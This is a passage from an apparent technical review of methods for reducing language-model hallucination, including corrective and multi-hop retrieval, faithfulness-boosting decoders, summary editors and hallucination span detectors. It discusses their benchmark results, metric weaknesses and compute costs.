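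Another option is to search every time and then decide whether to trust the results. Corrective RAG (CRAG) uses a small trained model to score each passage for relevance. If a passage scores well, CRAG keeps its most relevant parts. If all the passages score badly, it discards them and searches the web. If the scores fall in between, it combines both sources. Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, rebuilt the system with free components and tested it on 1,385 PopQA questions about obscure subjects. CRAG answered 54.4% correctly, compared with 51.4% for plain RAG. However, plain RAG read only the top passage, so some of the 3-point difference may come from CRAG reading more text. With a Wikipedia search added for the uncertain cases, CRAG answered 53.2% correctly. Each figure comes from a single run.

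### Choosing passages and checking answers

Researchers have tested correction during generation much less than retrieval on multi-hop benchmarks. Several decoders that weigh a passage against the model's memory have been tested on HotpotQA, and CounterRefine's second pass gained about 4 to 6 points there, but most of those tests supplied the relevant paragraphs. *Self-Correcting RAG* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides more useful evidence because it improved the passages and the model's use of them separately.

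The first part of their system chooses passages. Suppose that the three best matches for the *Northern Quay* question are reviews of the film that all name Ana Ruiz as its director. The second and third reviews add nothing, but they take up the space that her biography needs. The selector therefore groups passages with similar embeddings and takes at most one from each group. From the combinations that remain, it looks for the most valuable one that fits its budgets for length and repetition:

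maximise Σ v · x, subject to Σ w · x ≤ C.

x is 1 for a chosen passage and 0 for any other, and v is the passage's estimated value. w lists how much of each budget the passage uses, and C lists the budgets, including 1,500 tokens of text. Solving this exactly would take too long, so the program uses an approximation. The selector can only choose from passages the search has found. If Ruiz's biography isn't one of them, removing the extra reviews doesn't help.

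The second part generates several partial answers and explores the promising ones further, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. At each step, the model either continues the text or requests another search. A separate model then estimates whether each piece of evidence supports, contradicts or has no bearing on each sentence. The score of an answer with L sentences is

R = (1/L) Σ max over the evidence of (a · P(support) + b · P(no bearing) + c · P(contradiction)),

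where c is −2, a heavy penalty. The formula has an odd consequence. Suppose that a is 1 and b is 0, and that the draft says Ruiz was born in Madrid. Her biography contradicts this with probability 0.90 and supports it with probability 0.02, which gives 0.02 − 1.80 = −1.78. The film page has almost no bearing on the claim, with probabilities of 0.03 and 0.02, which gives −0.04. Because the formula takes the highest value, the sentence scores −0.04 and escapes most of the penalty. The system would still prefer "Cadiz", which the biography supports and which would score about 0.9. But it would barely punish a contradicted answer if no alternative had support.

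Xu, Wu and colleagues used Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 questions from each of five sets, three of them multi-hop, and 2,556 from MultiHop-RAG, which tests resistance to misleading documents. These are averages over all six:

| | Exact match | Needed passages in the top five | Claims supported by the passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | 25.8% | 49.6% | 52% |
| Selector only | 34.5% | 71.8% | 58% |
| Tree search only | 31.2% | 50.1% | 82% |
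| Both | 37.1% | 72.0% | 85% |

The selector raised exact match by 8.7 points on its own and by 5.9 when added to the tree search. The tree search raised it by 5.4 points on its own and by 2.6 when added to the selector. Better evidence therefore contributed more to correct answers than better use of that evidence, and the two gains partly overlapped. The tree search had a much larger effect on faithfulness, raising the share of supported claims by about 30 points.

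The same model guided the search and measured support, so the system could have favoured answers that the model wrongly scored as supported. To check this, Xu and colleagues asked people to rate answers to difficult HotpotQA and MuSiQue questions without telling them which system had written each answer. The raters found that the evidence supported 83.6% of the full system's output, 64.3% of CRAG's and 53.0% of naive RAG's, so the improvement in faithfulness seems real.

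The accuracy gains are less certain. The full system beat the best alternative by only 1.2 points on MuSiQue and 1.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and it lost to CRAG on HotpotQA. The naive baseline also looks weak, with 25.8% exact match on HotpotQA and 14.8% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Naive RAG in the 35-method comparison scored 38.6% and 30.2% with a model of similar size and all of Wikipedia to search. Different questions, models and prompts could explain some of that difference, but the full system's scores of 41.8% and 31.2% are not far above the other study's results with a single keyword search.

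Xu, Wu and colleagues say their naive baseline uses embedding search, but its retrieval scores match those Peng and colleagues report for BM25 to the first decimal place on all four datasets the two studies share. The 22-point gain in retrieval may therefore be measured from a different baseline than the one they describe.

### Building a chain of evidence

Peng and colleagues start with a strong search and try to make its results easier to use. Their system, NeocorRAG, breaks retrieved text into simple facts that link two things. From these it can assemble a chain such as "*Northern Quay*, directed by, Ana Ruiz; Ana Ruiz, born in, Cadiz". It works in four steps:

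1. HippoRAG2, a retriever that uses links between facts, returns a ranked list of passages.
2. Starting from the names in the question, the program follows facts from one to the next and drops those with too little similarity to the question.
3. A small language model writes out the most useful chains. The program blocks every token that would depart from a chain found in step 2, so the model cannot invent a link.
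4. The program keeps the highest-ranked passages and discards any lower-ranked ones that contribute nothing to a chain. The answering model receives the remaining passages together with the chains.

The third step resembles the method that forces a model to quote its sources exactly. It constrains only the chain, and the model then writes its answer as usual.

The results allow a rough separation of better evidence from better use. Moving from BM25 to HippoRAG2 changes which passages the model receives. Moving from HippoRAG2 to NeocorRAG starts from almost the same passages, but filters them and adds the chains. With Llama 3.3 70B writing the answers, the token F1 scores were:

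| | BM25 | HippoRAG2 | NeocorRAG | Gain from better search | Gain from filtering and chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 59.0 | 63.3 | 65.6 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| HotpotQA | 62.3 | 75.5 | 78.3 | 13.2 | 2.8 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 51.2 | 71.0 | 76.1 | 19.8 | 5.1 |
| MuSiQue | 28.8 | 48.6 | 52.6 | 19.8 | 4.0 |

On the multi-hop sets, better search helped about four to five times as much as filtering and chains. On Natural Questions, where one passage is enough, neither made a large difference. This fits the other results, since missing passages hurt most when a question needs several.

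Much of NeocorRAG's gain comes from discarding passages. On HotpotQA with a 3-billion-parameter model, F1 was 55.7% with HippoRAG2 and 66.8% with the full system. Adding the chains without discarding any passages gave only 57.0%. Letting the small model write chains freely gave 58.7%, so constraining the chains matters too. A cruder way of finding chains gave 49.5%, which is worse than using no chains.

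Peng and colleagues also gave the models only the correct documents, so there was nothing to filter out. The chains then added an average of 4 points for the 3-billion-parameter model but only 0.8 for the 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model could apparently connect the facts without the chains.

One paper argues that the field overvalues search, because finding a larger share of the needed passages does not bring an equal rise in correct answers. Its evidence is a "recall conversion rate", the F1 score divided by the share of needed passages found, which falls as search improves. But the model can answer some questions from memory. On Natural Questions, BM25 finds 56.1% of the needed passages and the model scores 59.0%, a conversion rate of 105%. Finding more passages for questions the model can already answer will lower the rate even if the model reads every passage perfectly. The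 rate is therefore a poor measure of how much evidence the model fails to use, and the raw F1 scores show more benefit from search than the paper's argument implies.

### Models trained to search

FLARE, DRAGIN and IRCoT search according to hand-written rules. Since 2025, many researchers have instead trained models to decide when to search and what to search for. Typically, the model writes out its reasoning, sends queries and reads the results along the way, and then answers. Reinforcement learning then adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. *ReSearch* (2025), for example, trains a model this way without labelled reasoning steps. A reward for the final answer alone can't distinguish a good query from a lucky one, so newer papers such as *PiCA* (2026) and *ARBOR* (2026) try to credit individual steps.

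CoRAG, which learned to issue a chain of queries from training data built for that purpose, is a useful test of the general idea. Peng and colleagues compared it with HippoRAG2, which searches once, and with NeocorRAG. With the 70-billion-parameter model, the F1 scores were:

| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG2, one search | 63.3 | 75.5 | 71.0 | 48.6 |
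| CoRAG, trained to search repeatedly | 54.5 | 75.1 | 75.1 | 52.9 |
| NeocorRAG, one search and evidence chains | 65.6 | 78.3 | 76.1 | 52.6 |

CoRAG's results closely resemble IRCoT's. It does better than a single search on 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, about the same on HotpotQA and clearly worse on Natural Questions. Learning to search repeatedly helped where later queries depend on earlier answers, but the system did not learn to keep the original question when it already worked as a query. With the 3-billion-parameter model, CoRAG averaged 41.1% and HippoRAG2 45.7%. Peng and colleagues think CoRAG depends too heavily on the ability of the model that runs it.

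NeocorRAG, which requires no training, matched or beat CoRAG on all four sets, so these scores do not show that training has made hand-built methods obsolete. The scores also come from the developers of a competing system. *Search-R1* (2025) describes a fairer comparison, in which all methods get the same retriever, document collection, number of passages and base model. Its retrieval baselines are naive RAG, IRCoT and Search-o1. None of these uses token probabilities to decide when to search, so the comparison does not directly test whether a trained model beats FLARE or DRAGIN. However, DRAGIN and IRCoT were about equal in the 35-method comparison, so a trained model that clearly beats IRCoT on multi-hop questions would probably beat DRAGIN as well.

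Training removes the need for a separate trigger because the model decides when to search as part of its reasoning. But it must still learn when a search is worthwhile. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) trains agents not to call tools they don't need. Trained search also differs from the other remedies here because it changes the model's weights, which many users of commercial models cannot do.

### Matching strings

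Most of these scores depend on comparing strings, and the choice of comparison can change the conclusion. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also report exact match. The table shows how many points naive RAG gained over closed-book answering by each measure:

| | Answer contains reference | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | +5.0 | +0.2 |
| SQuAD | +13.6 | +9.6 |
| TriviaQA | −2.6 | −7.0 |
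| 2WikiMultiHopQA | +5.6 | 0.0 |
| HotpotQA | +12.4 | +10.6 |
| MuSiQue | −0.6 | −1.2 |

The gains on SQuAD and HotpotQA appear under both measures, but those on Natural Questions and 2WikiMultiHopQA disappear under exact match, probably because a model given a passage writes longer answers. Exact match scores these as wrong even when they are right, while the other measure can count them as correct by accident, so the true figures probably lie between the two columns. IRCoT still beats naive RAG on 2WikiMultiHopQA by 6 points of exact match.

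Rowen, a method that checks whether a model's answers agree across English and Chinese, is an extreme case of how much results can depend on the measure used. On Natural Questions, 49.4% of its answers contained the reference, which is level with naive RAG, but only 0.2% matched the reference exactly. Models trained to search have a particular advantage under exact match if they are trained and tested on the same datasets, because they can learn the expected form of the answers as well as how to search.

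### Memorised answers and shortcuts

A model may have seen the test questions in its training text. Mala and colleagues consider this unlikely for HotpotQA because people wrote its questions and reasoning chains for the dataset, even if the underlying facts appear elsewhere. That argument is weaker now, because the questions and answers have been public since 2018 and a model can memorise a unique question as easily as any other once it is on the web. The FLAN-T5 models scored above 80% on Natural Questions after training on it, which shows how much familiarity with a dataset can help.

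Memorisation raises the closed-book score, which leaves fewer errors for retrieval to correct. But it makes decoding methods look better, because they can only bring out an answer that the model already has some tendency to give.

Some answers are also easy to guess. In Yalavarthi's test, CRAG answered 85.8% of the questions about countries correctly, 28.9% of those about directors and 5% of those about religions. When the relevance scorer had rejected every passage, the model still got 73% of the country questions right, but none of the director questions. There are few countries to choose from, and a name often hints at the right one. The overall score of 54.4% therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions.

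HotpotQA has a related weakness. Systems can answer some of its questions without linking facts, using shortcuts that MuSiQue was designed to remove, so a high HotpotQA score is weak evidence that a system links facts. These shortcuts can also hide the value of a second search, which may be one reason IRCoT gained so little on HotpotQA.

Bamboogle addresses a different shortcut with 125 two-hop questions that a popular search engine could not answer directly when the dataset was written, although Wikipedia contained both facts. It is therefore a good test of the claim that one web search is usually enough. But search engines change, and a page published since then may answer one of the questions in a single sentence.

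### Small collections and small samples

HotpotQA has two versions. One requires the system to search Wikipedia, and the other provides ten paragraphs for each question, two of which are relevant. A program that picked five of those ten at random would find one of the two relevant paragraphs on average, so high retrieval scores in this version are not very impressive.

Many studies pool the paragraphs supplied with each question into one collection. Searching this collection is harder than choosing among ten paragraphs but much easier than searching Wikipedia. The HotpotQA collection in *Self-Correcting RAG* has 9,811 passages for 1,000 questions, while Lewis and colleagues searched 21 million chunks of Wikipedia. A full Wikipedia index would contain many more pages about films with similar titles and directors with similar names. HippoRAG2 found 96.3% of the needed HotpotQA passages, a result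 that would be hard to repeat at that scale.

Scores are also less certain when a test has fewer questions. If a system gets about half of them right, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1 point for the 7,405 HotpotQA questions that *ReSearch* used and 4 points for a sample of 500. ARBOR's tests used 200 questions each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, which gives a margin of about 7 points, and all 125 from Bamboogle, which gives about 9. Comparing two systems on the same questions reduces the uncertainty, but a 2-point lead on Bamboogle is still a difference of only two or three questions.

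## Summarisation, where the evidence is already in the prompt

On the multi-hop benchmarks, retrieval helped mainly by finding passages that the model lacked. A model summarising a news article already has the article in its prompt. It usually errs by adding claims that the article does not support or by distorting what the article says, for example by swapping a name or number. Fetching more documents does not directly address either error, so the case for retrieval is much weaker for summaries than for open questions.

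An outside search can make a summary more accurate but less faithful to its source. Suppose an article about *Northern Quay* wrongly gives the birthplace of its director, Ana Ruiz, as Seville, and the summary repeats this. A system that looks her up may change "Seville" to "Cadiz", which is correct but contradicts the article.

*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the supplied documents as the only authority, so it counts any claim they don't support as an error, even if the claim is true.

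Search is still useful when the source may be wrong, because a summariser that reads only the article is unlikely to detect the error. But if the search results contradict the article, the system should tell the user instead of silently changing the summary.

### Long sources and several sources

When a source is too long for the prompt, or so long that the model misses parts of it, the system has to retrieve the relevant passages from within the source. Summarising several documents presents a similar problem. Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, used MiniCheck, a model that checks claims against documents, to score summaries written by Llama 3 8B. The summaries scored 76.0 on CNN/DailyMail, where each covers one news article, but 60.5 on Multi-News, where each covers several.

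One system raised MiniCheck scores to 87.6 on CNN/DailyMail and 83.2 on Multi-News without any retrieval. It generates several summaries, pools their sentences and selects a few that are relevant, well supported and not repetitive. The selector uses automatic factuality scores, so the improvement may partly reflect agreement between similar metrics. However, when people compared 100 pairs of CNN/DailyMail summaries, they preferred the selected version in 61 cases and the ordinary one in 26. The method needs more computation because the model writes several summaries to produce one.

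### Favouring words from the source

Decoding-time correction suits summarisation better than open-domain question answering because the document whose influence it amplifies is, by definition, the right one. Context-aware decoding (CAD), one such method, improved summary scores in 2023.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, use a simpler rule. They took the idea from watermarking, where a program slightly favours certain tokens so that it can later recognise text that the model wrote. Their program favours tokens that occur in the source:

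new logit = old logit + bonus, if the token occurs in the source.

There are three versions:

- Static boosting gives every source token the same bonus.
- Context-aware boosting uses a larger bonus if the source strongly changes the model's prediction. The program measures the change once, before the model starts writing, as a Jensen–Shannon divergence D between 0 and 1. The bonus is then minimum + (maximum − minimum) · D.
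- Token-aware boosting gives more of that bonus to source tokens that receive a lot of attention or whose meaning is close to the rest of the source.

In the first softmax example, Madrid had a logit of 5, Cadiz 4 and Seville 2. If only Cadiz appears in the source, a static bonus of 2 raises its probability from 26% to about 72%. But if Madrid also appears in the source, as the city where Ruiz studied, both cities get the bonus and Madrid stays ahead. Static boosting can therefore discourage additions from outside the source, but it does little to prevent distortions that rearrange the source's words.

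A modest bonus may often be enough. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations*, looked at questions that a model got wrong even though the answer was in its prompt. In 66% of these cases, the correct token was among the ten most likely, and in 43% it ranked second to fourth. These were short answers, so the finding may not carry over to summaries, which have many more valid ways to continue.

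Zhang and colleagues compared boosting with CAD and two adaptive variants of it. ADACAD varies the strength of CAD's contrast according to how much the document changes the prediction, and COIECD treats tokens that conflict with the model's memory differently from the rest. The table shows scores from FactKB, an automatic judge of whether a summary is factually consistent with its article. XSum consists of news articles with one-sentence summaries, which usually paraphrase more freely than those in CNN/DailyMail:

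| | CAD | ADACAD | COIECD | Context-aware boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CNN/DailyMail* | | | | |
| Mistral 7B | 96.4 | 85.7 | 75.1 | 95.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 97.3 | 90.0 | 80.2 | 98.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.6 | 87.7 | 83.5 | 97.2 |
| *XSum* | | | | |
| Mistral 7B | 39.2 | 29.2 | 27.1 | 56.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 26.9 | 38.8 | 9.5 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.8 | 42.8 | 51.9 | 66.9 |

Boosting was about level with CAD on CNN/DailyMail and led it by 17 to 28 points on XSum. ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human-written summary, changed by 2 points or less in either direction. The comparison leaves out ordinary decoding, so it doesn't measure how much any of the decoders improved the summaries.

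Boosting did much worse on NQ-Swap, which scores a model on how often it repeats a name planted in the document. With Llama 3 8B, context-aware boosting gave the planted answer 34.9% of the time, against 58.5% for CAD and 86.5% for ADACAD. This is probably because boosting never lowers the score of the remembered answer. If the remembered answer, Madrid, starts 4 points ahead of the planted one, Cadiz, a bonus of 2 for Cadiz still leaves Madrid ahead. CAD and ADACAD subtract the prediction made without the document, which lowers Madrid's score directly. This matters for news, because an article about a new minister or a revised death toll often contradicts what the model learned in training.

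Three experts also rated outputs for faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. Token-aware boosting averaged 4.31, ADACAD 4.03 and CAD 3.82. These ratings are hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures, because half of the rated examples came from NQ-Swap, where token-aware boosting had given the document's answer far less often than ADACAD. Token-aware boosting is also slow, taking 10.4 seconds per CNN/DailyMail summary, compared with 1.4 for static boosting and 2.0 for context-aware boosting.

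### What a FactKB score can establish

FactKB is a classifier built on a language model with extra training on facts from knowledge bases. A higher score means the classifier rates a set of summaries as more consistent with their articles. The score does not identify which claim is wrong or measure whether a summary covers the important points.

Other automatic judges often disagree with it. These are some of Wang and colleagues' results for CNN/DailyMail summaries without any sentence selection. BART is an older summarisation model, SimCLS picks the best of several complete summaries, and FactCC is a classifier trained on artificially corrupted ones:

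| | FactKB | MiniCheck | FactCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 98.5 | 95.0 | 75.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.5 | 76.0 | 46.8 |
| SimCLS | 80.8 | 83.3 | 59.5 |

FactKB gives BART and Llama 3 the same score, but their scores differ by 19 points on MiniCheck and 29 on FactCC. SimCLS scores well below Llama 3 on FactKB and above it on the other two. These numbers don't show which metric is right, but a score of 98.5 clearly does not mean that 98.5% of the summaries are free of errors.

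We can therefore learn very little from differences of one to three points near the top of FactKB's scale, like those between CAD and boosting on CNN/DailyMail. The XSum gains are too large to dismiss this way, but some of them may still come from more literal wording, because a bonus for source words encourages copying, and a summary that copies has fewer chances to contradict its article.

### Editing a finished summary

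Researchers were building separate editors for summaries before chatbots became common. In *Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization*, Balachandran, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2022) trained an editor called FactEdit. They had few wrong summaries paired with corrections, so they made their own by blanking out a phrase in a correct summary, having a model suggest ways to fill the gap, and using suggestions ranked between 5th and 15th as errors. For "Ana Ruiz was born in", the first suggestion might be "Cadiz" and the eighth, which could be used as an error, "Valencia". A second model then learned to restore the original summary using relevant passages from the article.

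FactEdit reportedly raised one factuality score by an average of about 11 points on CNN/DailyMail and 31 on XSum, across nine older summarisers. The CNN/DailyMail average appears to leave out the one system whose summaries got worse. Including it reduces the gain to about 8 points. Some of the summarisers were also very weak, including one that scored below 1% on XSum before editing.

BART, a stronger summariser, left little room for improvement. Over the full test sets, the same score rose by only 0.5 points on CNN/DailyMail and 0.1 on XSum. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, BART's CNN/DailyMail summaries scored 95.0 on MiniCheck without editing and 94.8 with it.

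FactEdit often rewrote correct summaries too. When it edited every summary, FactCC scores fell for four of the five CNN/DailyMail systems in the nine-system test. Balachandran and colleagues therefore recommend first using FactCC to select faulty summaries for editing, and with this filter three of those four systems scored higher than before editing. This evidence is weaker because FactCC was used both to select the summaries and to score the results, but the other score mostly improved as well.

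Such metrics also made it hard to tell whether an editor had corrected anything. Gao, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Reference Matters*, had people check 4,000 summaries of short conversations and correct the errors with as few changes as possible. About 40% of the summaries contained errors. The researchers then scored the faulty summaries and their corrections with four common factuality metrics, none of which reliably gave the corrected version a higher score. FactCC gave the two versions equal scores more than 90% of the time.

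They therefore counted how many of an editor's changes matched the human ones. Their measure combines precision P, the share of the editor's changes that were right, with recall R, the share of the needed changes that it made. It gives precision more weight, to penalise unnecessary edits:

F0.5 = 1.25 · P · R / (0.25 · P + R).

The best editors scored about 16% on one set of conversations and 10% on the other. For comparison, an editor would score about 17% if it made five changes to a text with ten errors and only one change was correct. Editors trained on errors generated by FactEdit's method scored only 9% on the first set. These scores somewhat understate the editors' performance, because each summary had only one human correction and a different valid one would count as wrong. The editors were also small models by current standards.

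### Checking news summaries against the web

Larger models can revise a summary without special training. *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes, 2025) tested Chain-of-Verification and RARR, two methods that ask questions about a draft and rewrite it to fit the answers, on 819 news summaries from a dataset with planted errors. In one summary, the James Webb Space Telescope helped biologists, instead of astronomers, observe distant galaxies.

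GPT-4o mini ran both methods. It answered the questions from memory, from search results or from the original article. A language model then compared each revision with the correct summary, using a scoring method called G-Eval. The table gives overall quality first and factuality second, both out of 100:

| Evidence for the check | Chain-of-Verification | RARR |
|---|---|---|
| Model's memory | 50 / 45 | 65 / 62 |
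| DuckDuckGo snippets | 47 / 42 | 60 / 49 |
| Google snippets | 56 / 50 | 67 / 56 |
| Bing snippets | 49 / 46 | 69 / 60 |
| Passages from full web articles | not tested | 63–64 / 50–51 |
| Original article | 70 / 63 | 75 / 67 |

The original article was the best evidence for both methods. With RARR, the average estimated probability that a revision contradicted the correct summary was 19% using the article, compared with 35% using Bing snippets and 40% using memory. A system that still has the article should therefore check the summary against it before searching the web.

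Vladika and colleagues conclude that effective correction needs external search, but their results only partly support this. Bing and Google snippets improved RARR's overall quality but lowered its factuality score from 62, using the model's memory alone, to 60 or less. For Chain-of-Verification, Google helped, Bing barely helped, and DuckDuckGo made the results worse.

Memory may have done so well because many of the planted errors were implausible. For example, a model can flag a claim that biologists were studying galaxies without consulting the article. A plausible but wrong name or date would be much harder to catch from memory. The results also omit the scores of the uncorrected summaries, so they don't show how much any version improved on its draft.

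Search snippets worked better than passages from full articles, although the full articles contained more information. The program chose five passages by their similarity to the question, and these often included irrelevant material. The best search engine depended on the method and the model. Bing did best with RARR and GPT-4o mini, but Google did slightly better with RARR and Llama 3.1 70B. DuckDuckGo usually did worst, though it was free.

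RARR changed the draft much less than Chain-of-Verification did. One faulty summary called the media company Ozy "triumphant" and "thriving", when the article described a struggling company whose founder had been arrested for fraud. RARR replaced the wrong words and left most of the sentence alone. Chain-of-Verification named the chief executive and added that the chairman had stepped down. It also said that he had been arrested, and then that there was no information about his arrest. Even when they are true, such additions turn a summary of one article into a report on its subject.

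People who rated ten examples preferred RARR's revisions, giving them an average of 6.8 out of 10, compared with 5.4 for Chain-of-Verification's. The difference may come more from the prompts than from the methods, since RARR's prompt included six worked examples of small edits and Chain-of-Verification's had none.

### Finding the words that need correcting

Span-level detection marks which words are wrong, so a reviser is less likely to damage correct text. Most research on span-level detection uses RAGTruth, a collection of about 18,000 model outputs in which people marked every span that contradicts the source or lacks support in it. The outputs are news summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of businesses written from structured data.

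For *LettuceDetect*, Kovács and Recski (2025) trained a small model with 396 million parameters on this collection. The model reads the source and the output together and estimates the probability that the source does not support each output token. The program then joins neighbouring tokens with probabilities above 50% into spans. It can check 30 to 60 outputs per second on one graphics processor, so it would add little computing time to summarising.

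*Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (Yamada and Arase, 2026) detects errors by hiding each output word and testing whether a model can recover it from the source. If not, the method marks the word as an error. It also identifies the most relevant source word, which helps a person check the result. In *SOPO*, Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter detector using guiding questions from a larger model about the detector's mistakes. They also report results for RL4HS, another detector trained by reinforcement learning, and for GPT-5 with a suitable prompt.

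The table shows how well these systems find errors in RAGTruth's summaries. Precision is the share of marked characters that are really wrong, recall is the share of wrong characters that the system marks, and F1 combines the two with equal weight. The last two columns apply these rates to 100 summaries of 1,000 characters each. Yamada and Arase found that 2.9% of the characters in the test summaries were wrong, which would be 2,900 of the 100,000:

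| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Wrong characters missed | Correct characters marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | 60.2% | 35.5% | 44.6% | 1,870 | 680 |
| Yamada and Arase | 42.8% | 38.0% | 40.3% | 1,800 | 1,470 |
| RL4HS, 14 billion parameters | 64.2% | 52.3% | 57.6% | 1,380 | 850 |
| SOPO | 70.1% | 46.2% | 55.7% | 1,560 | 570 |
| GPT-5 | 24.9% | 68.4% | 36.5% | 920 | 5,980 |

Summaries are harder for LettuceDetect than RAGTruth's other tasks, where its F1 is 64.4% for answers to questions and 60.0% for business descriptions. Deciding whether a summary contains any error is easier than locating the error, and SOPO reaches an F1 of 71.9% on the easier task.

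A reviser that edits only the marked text leaves any missed error in the summary, so even a perfect reviser guided by RL4HS would correct only about half of the wrong text. After a false alarm, a reviser that compares the marked words with the article can leave them unchanged, but one that rewrites everything it receives may introduce a new error, as FactEdit sometimes did. When a person does the checking, a false alarm wastes time but usually does no other harm. Yu and colleagues argue that missing an error in such audits can do much more harm than raising an extra alarm.

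GPT-5's many false alarms might therefore be acceptable when a human editor is checking an important document, though the editor would have to look at about three correct characters for every wrong one. SOPO or RL4HS is safer for automatic rewriting.

Contradictions seem to be harder to detect than unsupported additions. Yamada and Arase checked a sample of their detector's decisions by hand and found that it had misjudged 32 of 41 words that contradicted the source, but only 12 of 71 that merely lacked support. Their method tends to accept a wrong city in a sentence about a birthplace, possibly because the city still fits the source quite well.

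All these scores also depend on how carefully people marked the errors. Yu and colleagues report that a second round of annotation on 408 of RAGTruth's answers and summaries increased the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. LettuceDetect had 91.2% precision but only 13.5% recall against the new labels. Some of its apparent false alarms were probably real errors that the first annotators overlooked, and it missed far more errors than the original labels suggested.

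Their own detector, RT4CHART, splits the output into claims and compares each one with overlapping stretches of the source, then with the whole source. The second comparison catches claims whose support is spread over distant sentences. RT4CHART reached 33.6% recall and 50.8% precision on the same 408 outputs with GPT-4o mini as the judge. It often marks a whole sentence for one wrong word, which lowers its precision. When they asked GPT-4o mini to mark the errors in a single step, its F1 was 8.1%, compared with 40.4% for the full procedure.

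## Whether the gains survive stronger models and equal budgets

Most studies of these remedies compare them with a baseline that uses less compute, and many test only small models. Either choice can inflate the gains. If a method calls a model ten times, its advantage may come from the nine extra calls rather than its design. A correction method that helps a weak model may also have few errors left to fix in a strong one.

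### What each remedy costs to run

Naive RAG needs one search and one call to the model, with a longer prompt. DoLa, which contrasts a model's late and early layers, needs no search and adds a few per cent to the time per token. Context-aware decoding (CAD) predicts every token twice, so it can nearly double the computation.

The cost of draft revision varies far more. Li and Flanigan measured several methods on biographies, relative to an uncorrected RAG answer:

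| | Waiting time | Tokens | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected RAG | 1× | 1× | 1 |
| RAC | 3.9× | 3× | 1 |
| CRITIC | 8.1–10× | 21× | 3 |
| RARR | 70× | 21× | 1 per check question |
| EVER | 98–150× | 13× | 3 per sentence |

CRITIC has the model write a search query and revise its draft in each of three rounds. The lower time for EVER comes from a version that finishes the draft before correcting it, while the original corrects each sentence as it goes.

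If an uncorrected answer takes 5 seconds, RAC takes about 20 seconds, RARR about 6 minutes and EVER 8 to 13 minutes. EVER is slower than RARR despite using fewer tokens, probably because it works through the text one sentence at a time. A company that pays by the token might still prefer EVER to RARR.

The extra time can still be worthwhile. In GPT-4o's RAG drafts, EVER cut the share of unsupported facts from 7.3% to 3.5%, while RAC cut it only to 7.1%. Someone writing an encyclopedia entry might accept a ten-minute wait for the larger reduction, but few chatbot users would.

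### Searches and model calls

Systems that decide when to search are supposed to save money. Moskvoretskii and colleagues counted the average searches and model calls per question in their comparison of 35 methods. Each cell gives searches first, then calls:

| | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Best uncertainty trigger | 0.28 / 1.3 | 0.81 / 1.8 | 0.99 / 2.0 |
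| FLARE | 1.39 / 2.1 | 2.07 / 3.1 | 3.10 / 4.1 |
| IRCoT | 2.74 / 2.7 | 2.70 / 2.7 | 4.08 / 4.1 |
| DRAGIN | 2.06 / 4.1 | 2.24 / 4.5 | 3.15 / 6.3 |
| Rowen, comparing languages | 7.06 / 28.7 | 7.24 / 29.5 | 9.52 / 42.1 |

Rowen made about seven searches and 30 model calls per question on Natural Questions but was no more accurate than naive RAG. A version that also compares answers from different models made 55 calls per question on that dataset and 80 on MuSiQue.

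Uncertainty triggers are much cheaper than Rowen, but they can cost more than searching every time, because the model first has to answer from memory. On TriviaQA, the best trigger skipped 72% of the searches in return for 30% more model calls. On Natural Questions, it skipped only 19% and made 80% more calls, so it saves money only if a search costs more than about four calls. On MuSiQue, it searched for almost every question, which made the first call nearly always a waste. (This treats all calls as equally expensive. A call without passages has a shorter prompt, so the real threshold is somewhat lower.)

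The counts probably understate how much computation some triggers need. For every uncertainty method, the number of calls is one more than the number of searches, allowing for rounding, so the counts can't include the extra answers that a trigger must sample to check whether several answers agree. Triggers based on the entropy of a single answer don't need these extra samples, and they were almost as accurate.

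DRAGIN and IRCoT were about equally accurate on the multi-hop datasets, so the choice between them depends partly on the prices of searches and model calls. On MuSiQue, DRAGIN made about one fewer search and two more model calls, so it is cheaper there only if a search costs more than about 2.4 model calls.

### Spending the same budget more simply

A fair comparison would give the baseline the same budget as the remedy, most simply by putting more search results in the prompt. With FreshPrompt, most of the benefit came from the first few results. Going from one to five raised GPT-4's accuracy by 9.2 points, but going from ten to fifteen added only 2. An elaborate method that reads fifteen results should therefore have to beat naive RAG with fifteen results, not one.

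Another way to use the budget is to generate several answers to the same question and take the most common one. Suppose a model answers Cadiz 60% of the time and Madrid 40% of the time when asked where Ana Ruiz was born. If its attempts are independent, a vote among eleven answers picks Cadiz about 75% of the time. But if it answers Madrid 70.5% of the time, as in the earlier softmax example, the vote picks Madrid more than 90% of the time. Voting therefore reduces chance errors but reinforces an error the model makes most of the time. A remedy that takes as much compute as eleven answers is worth having if it corrects these persistent errors, and a comparison with voting would show whether it does.

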